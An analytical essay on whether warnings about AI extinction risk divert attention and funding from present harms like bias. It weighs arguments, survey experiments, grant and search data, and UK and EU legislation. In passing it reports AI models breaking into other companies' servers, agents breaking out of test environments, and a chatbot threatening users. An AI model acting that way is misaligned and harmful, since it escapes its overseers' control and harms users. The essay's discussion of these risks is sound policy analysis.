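Hendrycks gave the shortest reply, in the press release that the Center for AI Safety issued with the extinction statement. He said that while governments and companies deal with immediate risks such as misinformation, they "need to also seriously confront" the risk to human existence. He added that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had cooperated against the danger of nuclear war. These examples show that governments can work on more than one danger, but not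 that each danger gets enough money. The pandemic example also suggests that when attention is limited, governments neglect dangers that haven't happened yet, which is the opposite of what Wachter fears.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped to write the extinction statement and collect signatures, gave a fuller reply in August 2023. They argue that present harms and existential risk have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The program measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused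 tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles.

Brauner and Chan therefore propose measures against both kinds of danger: public control over computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. The case for audits is convincing, because auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for signs that a model can escape control. But government monitoring of very large amounts of computing power would not help the rejected job applicant, because a hiring program needs little of it. The common cause also connects the two kinds of danger less closely than it seems to. The health system could choose a better measure of need once somebody noticed the fault, but researchers have no comparably simple repair for the models that broke into other companies' servers.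 Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

### How likely and how grave the danger is

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the side of those worried about extinction, thinks Wachter's argument about attention matters less than whether the risk is real (Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). He sees a strong case for spending the effort elsewhere if the risk is imaginary, but thinks trying to silence the warnings is a mistake if it is real. He complains that critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for the risk. That complaint fits the comment of May 2023, in which Wachter and Mittelstadt gave no reasons for their view of where AI was heading. He also finds the quarrel lopsided, because people worried about extinction seldom ask bias researchers to keep quiet, while the reverse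 is common.

The philosopher Huw Price, who also co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on risk for a technology that might kill everyone.

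Price's rule would require Wachter to be almost certain that the "Terminator scenario" won't happen before dismissing it, and in 2023 she said only that it may or may not. But the rule covers only whether to take a danger seriously, not how much to spend on it. Price admits that time and money are finite and recommends that the same community work on near and distant dangers together. That recommendation is little help to a legislature that can pass only one AI bill.

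### Limited time and money

The critics answer that governments can't do everything at once. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has argued that putting hypothetical dangers first redirects money and legislators' attention. British regulators told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that they needed more funding, Computer Weekly reported. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, complained that talk of doom is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

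Even if attention is scarce, extinction risk and bias don't necessarily compete for it. Häggström describes two possibilities. If there is a fixed pool of attention for all the dangers of AI, focusing on extinction takes attention away from bias. But alarm about extinction could also enlarge the pool by drawing in people who had never thought about AI, and some of their attention might go to bias. Money and attention could also come from subjects unrelated to AI.

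In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues challenge the diversion claim more systematically. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They list four things that talk of extinction supposedly causes: hype and investment, executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does.

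Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported. Often, though, they show only that the critics haven't proved a cause, which is weaker than showing that there is none. They also grant that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with discrimination but do nothing to reduce existential risk.

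### Public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

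One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

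The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
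| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. If Wachter were right about the public, ratings of present harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or barely changed. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated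 the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, so the impact ratings are probably a rough measure.

In an earlier experiment from 2023, which Häggström cites, Friedrich found that people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI were more willing to support work on present harms. Together these results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about discrimination. But a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose which one gets their attention. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to months of news. By September 2026, when Coxon resigned, millions of people were discovering that AI researchers calculate the odds of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). As far as is known, nobody has repeated the experiments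 under those conditions.

A survey of the public is also poor evidence about legislators. A minister has to choose which bill gets time in parliament and which regulator gets new staff, and hears from lobbyists and scientific advisers as well as voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as if they were people, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that debate about distant dangers need not make people less aware of current ones. A forum post called *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the evidence allows, citing the experiments as proof that the diversion claim "simply is not true".

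### Grants and other signs of attention

There is much less evidence on funding. The main source is a review from late 2023, which Häggström and Swoboda et al. both rely on. Its author works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The review compares five signs of attention before and after the warnings of spring 2023: grants, new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, and the history of environmentalism.

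The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of work on present harms, made major grants in 2023 to organisations including the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's DAIR Institute. That November, ten American foundations announced more than 200 million dollars for such work, without a timetable. So work on present harms continued to receive funding. However, foundations take months to decide on a grant, and they may have settled some of these before the warnings about extinction. The figures also can't show what the organisations would have received without those warnings.

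On policy, the review relies mainly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The review's best evidence for Wachter's side is the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that countries and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, which is a sensible division of labour if they do so.

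Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023. The reviewer used a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" fell by the same amount. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden event moved several kinds of search at once, which the reviewer concedes is unrealistic. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

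Bender and other critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. This is weak evidence against diversion, since some of those followers may have come for the quarrel about extinction rather than the research on bias. The comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. Air in rich countries has become cleaner over the past decade even as climate change got more attention, but it might have improved faster without that competition.

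The reviewer later decided that the question was unimportant, reasoning that people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about distraction. This stronger version of Häggström's point goes too far, because two officials who agreed on every probability would still need to know whether a new safety institute would use up the money for enforcing equality law.

### Lawmakers in Brussels and London

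Lawmakers' actions are better evidence about the diversion claim than search traffic, and the EU's AI Act counts against the claim. The Act covers hiring programs and also puts extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the hiring rules in 2021, two years before the extinction warnings became front-page news, and the rules survived the final months of negotiation in 2023. At most, the warnings may have encouraged lawmakers to concentrate the duties for general-purpose models on the largest ones, which Wachter considers a mistake.

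The British government's actions give Wachter's argument more support. At Bletchley Park it launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and in February 2025 it renamed this body the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A public body with limited staff had openly set aside one of Wachter's main concerns in favour of dangers that ministers considered graver. But fraud and child abuse are present harms, and a government that had come to fear extinction would be unlikely to have removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The change shows that governments can give bias a lower priority than other concerns, but in this case the reason was probably national security rather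 than extinction.

Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy in Downing Street, objects to the institute for a different reason. He argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that technology companies nearly always promote work on model safety as an alternative to legislation. Parliament's human rights committee noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the institute has no statutory power and that developers cooperate with it voluntarily. If Mulgan is right, testing takes the place of binding law on every kind of danger, including extinction.

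The government also promised a law in July 2024, telling Parliament that it would seek to regulate the developers of "the most powerful" models. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a speaker at an October 2025 hearing quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" and expected it to do little about systems like ChatGPT. This is the clearest sign in Britain of what Wachter fears, a legislative plan that leaves out the AI people already use. But more than two years after the promise, the government had not introduced the bill, so the plan had not protected anyone from future models either.

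The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. The committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, began its inquiry in July 2025 and published the report on 14 September 2026. It heard a lot about extinction. Lord Alton, who chaired several sessions, quoted warnings by Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking to explain why the inquiry mattered (Alton (2025), in *Joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*). In December 2025 the committee questioned Mollick alongside Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025)).

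The committee nevertheless devoted most of its report to discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexual deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Its diagnosis, which is close to Wachter's, is that people often don't know AI has affected them and that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants an AI Bill and a single regulator, with prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also give everyone in the supply chain a duty of care that varied with their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee has not drafted the clauses, but such a duty would at least give a court a starting point for dividing the blame between the employer who rejected the applicant and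 the company that built the program.

Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the same proposals would ban AI powerful enough to threaten widespread and very serious harm, including superintelligence with "the capacity to evade effective human control". The members evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns. However, a human rights committee was always likely to write about rights, and it can only recommend laws. The committee attributes the lack of protection to the government concentrating on economic growth while taking steps against some risks, "especially around national security". Wachter similarly blamed enthusiasm for growth in July 2026.

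The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a very different remit, also combined the two subjects in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report is mainly about the most advanced models, and the committee was responding partly to AI agents that had broken out of test environments. It lists liability and redress for people harmed by AI among the gaps in British protection, along with the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems.
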